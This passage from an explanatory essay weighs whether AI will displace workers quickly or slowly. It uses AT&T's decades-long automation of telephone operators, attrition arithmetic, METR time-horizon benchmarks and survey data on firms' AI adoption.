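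But workers can be hurt even when the number of jobs falls slowly. The hand weavers' pay collapsed well before most of them left the trade.

### Why AT&T took so long

In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) used company records to explain the delay. AT&T tested automatic switches in the early 1900s and found that they saved little money and did not improve service. By 1917 its engineers expected automatic switching to cut the need for operators by 70 to 80 percent, but the company took another six decades to finish automating.

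At first, the main obstacle to replacing operators was that AT&T had designed the rest of its business around them. Operators helped callers who didn't know a number, timed calls and wrote billing tickets. Subscribers asked for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, and couldn't dial the name until AT&T added letters to the dial. The company also had to issue new directories, teach customers to make their own calls, and persuade sceptical local managers. Its accounts and rates changed too, because it was now paying for equipment instead of wages.

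Feigenbaum and Gross put this into a simple model. Each activity in the business, such as billing, combines its own task with the switching of calls. Its cost is roughly

cost = 1 − (α/2 × number of the two tasks automated) − (β if both tasks use the same method)

Here α is what automation saves and β is what the company gains when the two tasks fit together. If α is 0.20 and β is 0.15, the costs are:

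- everything manual: 1 − 0.15 = 0.85
- only the switching automated: 1 − 0.10 = 0.90
- everything automated: 1 − 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.65

Replacing only the operators raises the business's costs, even though the machine is cheaper than the people. It pays well to replace everything only if the savings cover the cost of changing every activity.

After the first thirty years, the spread of dial over the next sixty depended more on city size. An exchange with *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, so 1,000 subscribers have about 500,000 and 45,000 subscribers have about a billion. Dial therefore saved the most money in big cities. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least one dial exchange, compared with 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7 percent of smaller cities. The last manual exchange in the Bell system, on Santa Catalina Island in California,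 served a community of about 2,000 people.

Being a regulated monopoly might have slowed AT&T, but the state-run telephone systems in Britain and Australia took 64 and 79 years to go from their first automatic exchange to their last manual one. The effect of competition is harder to know. It might have sped up automation if a rival had designed its whole business around the dial, or slowed it if several companies had split the market and each been too small to afford the equipment.

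Feigenbaum and Gross think the AT&T case may help explain why AI had not yet caused a wave of automation when they wrote. Their point about reorganisation probably applies to AI too. Their point about firm size applies less well, because a small firm can subscribe to an AI model without buying equipment or rewiring a building.

### Shrinking without dismissals

Employers can cut a workforce quite fast without dismissing anyone. If 4 percent of an occupation's workers retire each year, 6 percent leave for other reasons and nobody is hired, the occupation shrinks by 10 percent a year, and only 35 percent of the jobs remain after ten years. The number of British stevedores fell by more than 90 percent in 40 years, an average of at least 5.6 percent a year. If 10 percent of stevedores had left each year, employers could have cut jobs at that pace and still hired a few people.

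The next table applies these rates to an occupation that starts with 1,000 workers.

| Yearly fall in jobs | Leave by choice in year 1 | Hired in year 1 | Dismissed in year 1 | Dismissed over five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 5.6% | 100 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 336 |
| 30% | 100 | 0 | 200 | 555 |

When an occupation loses up to 10 percent of its jobs a year, the only people who lose out are those who would have been hired. In the second row, employers dismiss nobody but hire fewer than half as many beginners as they used to. Above 10 percent, hiring has already stopped, so every further job cut is a dismissal. At 30 percent a year, more than half of the original workers could be dismissed within five years.

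Real departure rates vary a lot. For example, they were far higher among telephone operators than among British dockers. People also quit less when there are fewer jobs to go to. If the share who leave for other reasons fell from 6 percent to 3 percent, a 10 percent annual cut would mean dismissing 3 percent of the workforce each year.

### How fast AI is moving

AI models are improving much faster than employers are reorganising around them. The usual measure of improvement comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task it would complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

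In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish has been doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

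These are mostly software tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's day of work, since most jobs involve other people and knowledge that a newcomer lacks. In the update, models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

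The statistician William Fithian also questioned the time-horizon scale in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Results from real workplaces are less impressive. OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and failed 75 percent of the complex coding tasks involved in running its models, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

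Reliability is the bigger problem for an employer who wants to replace a worker entirely. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates implied that the best models in September could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. The companies' own data put that length at about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which is 133 and 177 times shorter. The 26.7 hours is extrapolated from a different index, not measured by METR, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But these problems would have to be enormous to explain the whole gap.

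AI adoption has been quick but shallow. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks American businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7 percent had used it to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10 percent had, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026). The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function. Under the broader question, the share rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

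Large firms use AI more than small ones, but the gap is much smaller than it was for dial telephones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated that AI use recently averaged 40.7 percent among firms with at least 250 employees, 22.1 percent among those with 10 to 19, and 23.3 percent among those with fewer than five.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher share of firms using AI, 69 percent, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. But the executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. A firm could count as a user in either survey if one manager drafted emails with a chatbot. By contrast, a telephone on the dial system needed no operator for a local call.

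Few firms report that AI has affected employment. In the Census survey for November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3 percent said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0 percent said it had reduced it, and the rest reported no change. Nine in ten of the executives reported no effect over the previous three years. They expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three, or about 0.2 percent a year. Attrition is many times larger than that, so it could cover the cuts. However, these answers predate the latest models, and the executives' employees expected a small increase in employment.

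### The argument for a fast shock

The argument that AI could displace workers quickly starts from how fast it is improving. METR estimated in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and predicts that the acceleration will continue. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

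AI may also reach employers faster than earlier machines did. The McKay stitcher could only sew soles, but one AI model can write software, answer customers and prepare accounts, and every subscriber can use an improved version on the same day. An agent that can use the same screen, email and files as an employee may also require less reorganisation than a telephone switch did. If so, AT&T's experience is a poor guide to how fast AI could displace workers.

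If many occupations shrank together, displaced workers would lose their usual ways of finding new work. In the past, they could look for the same job at another employer, move to another occupation, or go somewhere the machine had not reached. A customer service agent whose work AI has taken over would find the same software at other employers and in other towns. Clerical work, which once took in would-be telephone operators, is itself exposed to AI. Retraining would be risky if the new occupation might shrink before the course ended. Many of the remaining openings would be in less exposed work such as driving or care, which often pays less. Losing a job also costs workers more when unemployment is high.

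Manning and Aguirre counted 37.1 million Americans in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI. If those occupations shrank by 20 percent in a year and half of the reduction came from attrition, employers would dismiss roughly 3.7 million people. Between 2023 and 2025, about 1.1 million people a year lost jobs they had held for at least three years, for any reason. The 3.7 million is more than three times that number, although it would also include newer workers.

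### The argument that organisations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to improve quickly and call it transformative, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years because of safety risks and regulation. They see such bottlenecks as things to study and reform, not as reasons to dismiss the technology.

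They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and its results on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. It compared AI to electricity and the internet.

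The evidence from workplaces and from AT&T supports them on the general pace, but slow reorganisation protects some workers much better than others. A firm needs to change very little to leave a junior post unfilled, and the payroll records show reduced hiring of young workers in exposed occupations. A slow reorganisation can also end abruptly for the workers concerned, as it did on the night of a dial cutover. Established firms can also be overtaken while they hesitate, as American shoemakers' workshops were by the new factories, and a new accounting firm designed around AI would have nothing to reorganise.

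### What each side expects

Benchmark scores won't settle the dispute, because both sides expect them to keep rising. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, models will finish ten-week tasks by late 2027 and two-year tasks by late 2028. The *AI 2027* scenario is more aggressive. By Naam's account, it has AI doing work as early as 2027 that would take a person years.

Real work is a better test than benchmarks. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) predicts that until at least the end of 2029, AI will keep failing at some routine tasks and will be unsuitable where mistakes are unacceptable. Widespread unsupervised use in such settings before then would be strong evidence against the slow view, as would a rapid closing of the gap between benchmarks and the companies' internal results.

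The clearest sign of a fast shock to jobs would be several unrelated exposed occupations each shrinking by well over 10 percent a year nationwide. None of the national trades in the table shrank that fast on average. Attrition could not cover cuts that large, so dismissals would also rise, and they would show up in unemployment claims within weeks. If organisations determine the pace, exposed occupations should shrink by a few percent a year at most, mainly through unfilled posts, and the executives' forecast of a 0.7 percent cut by early 2029 should be roughly right.

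The Census survey is the obvious way to track AI adoption, but its wording keeps changing. On October 19, 2026, after an executive order, the bureau began asking businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. A jump or dip in the next figures may therefore reflect the new wording rather than a change in firms' use of AI.
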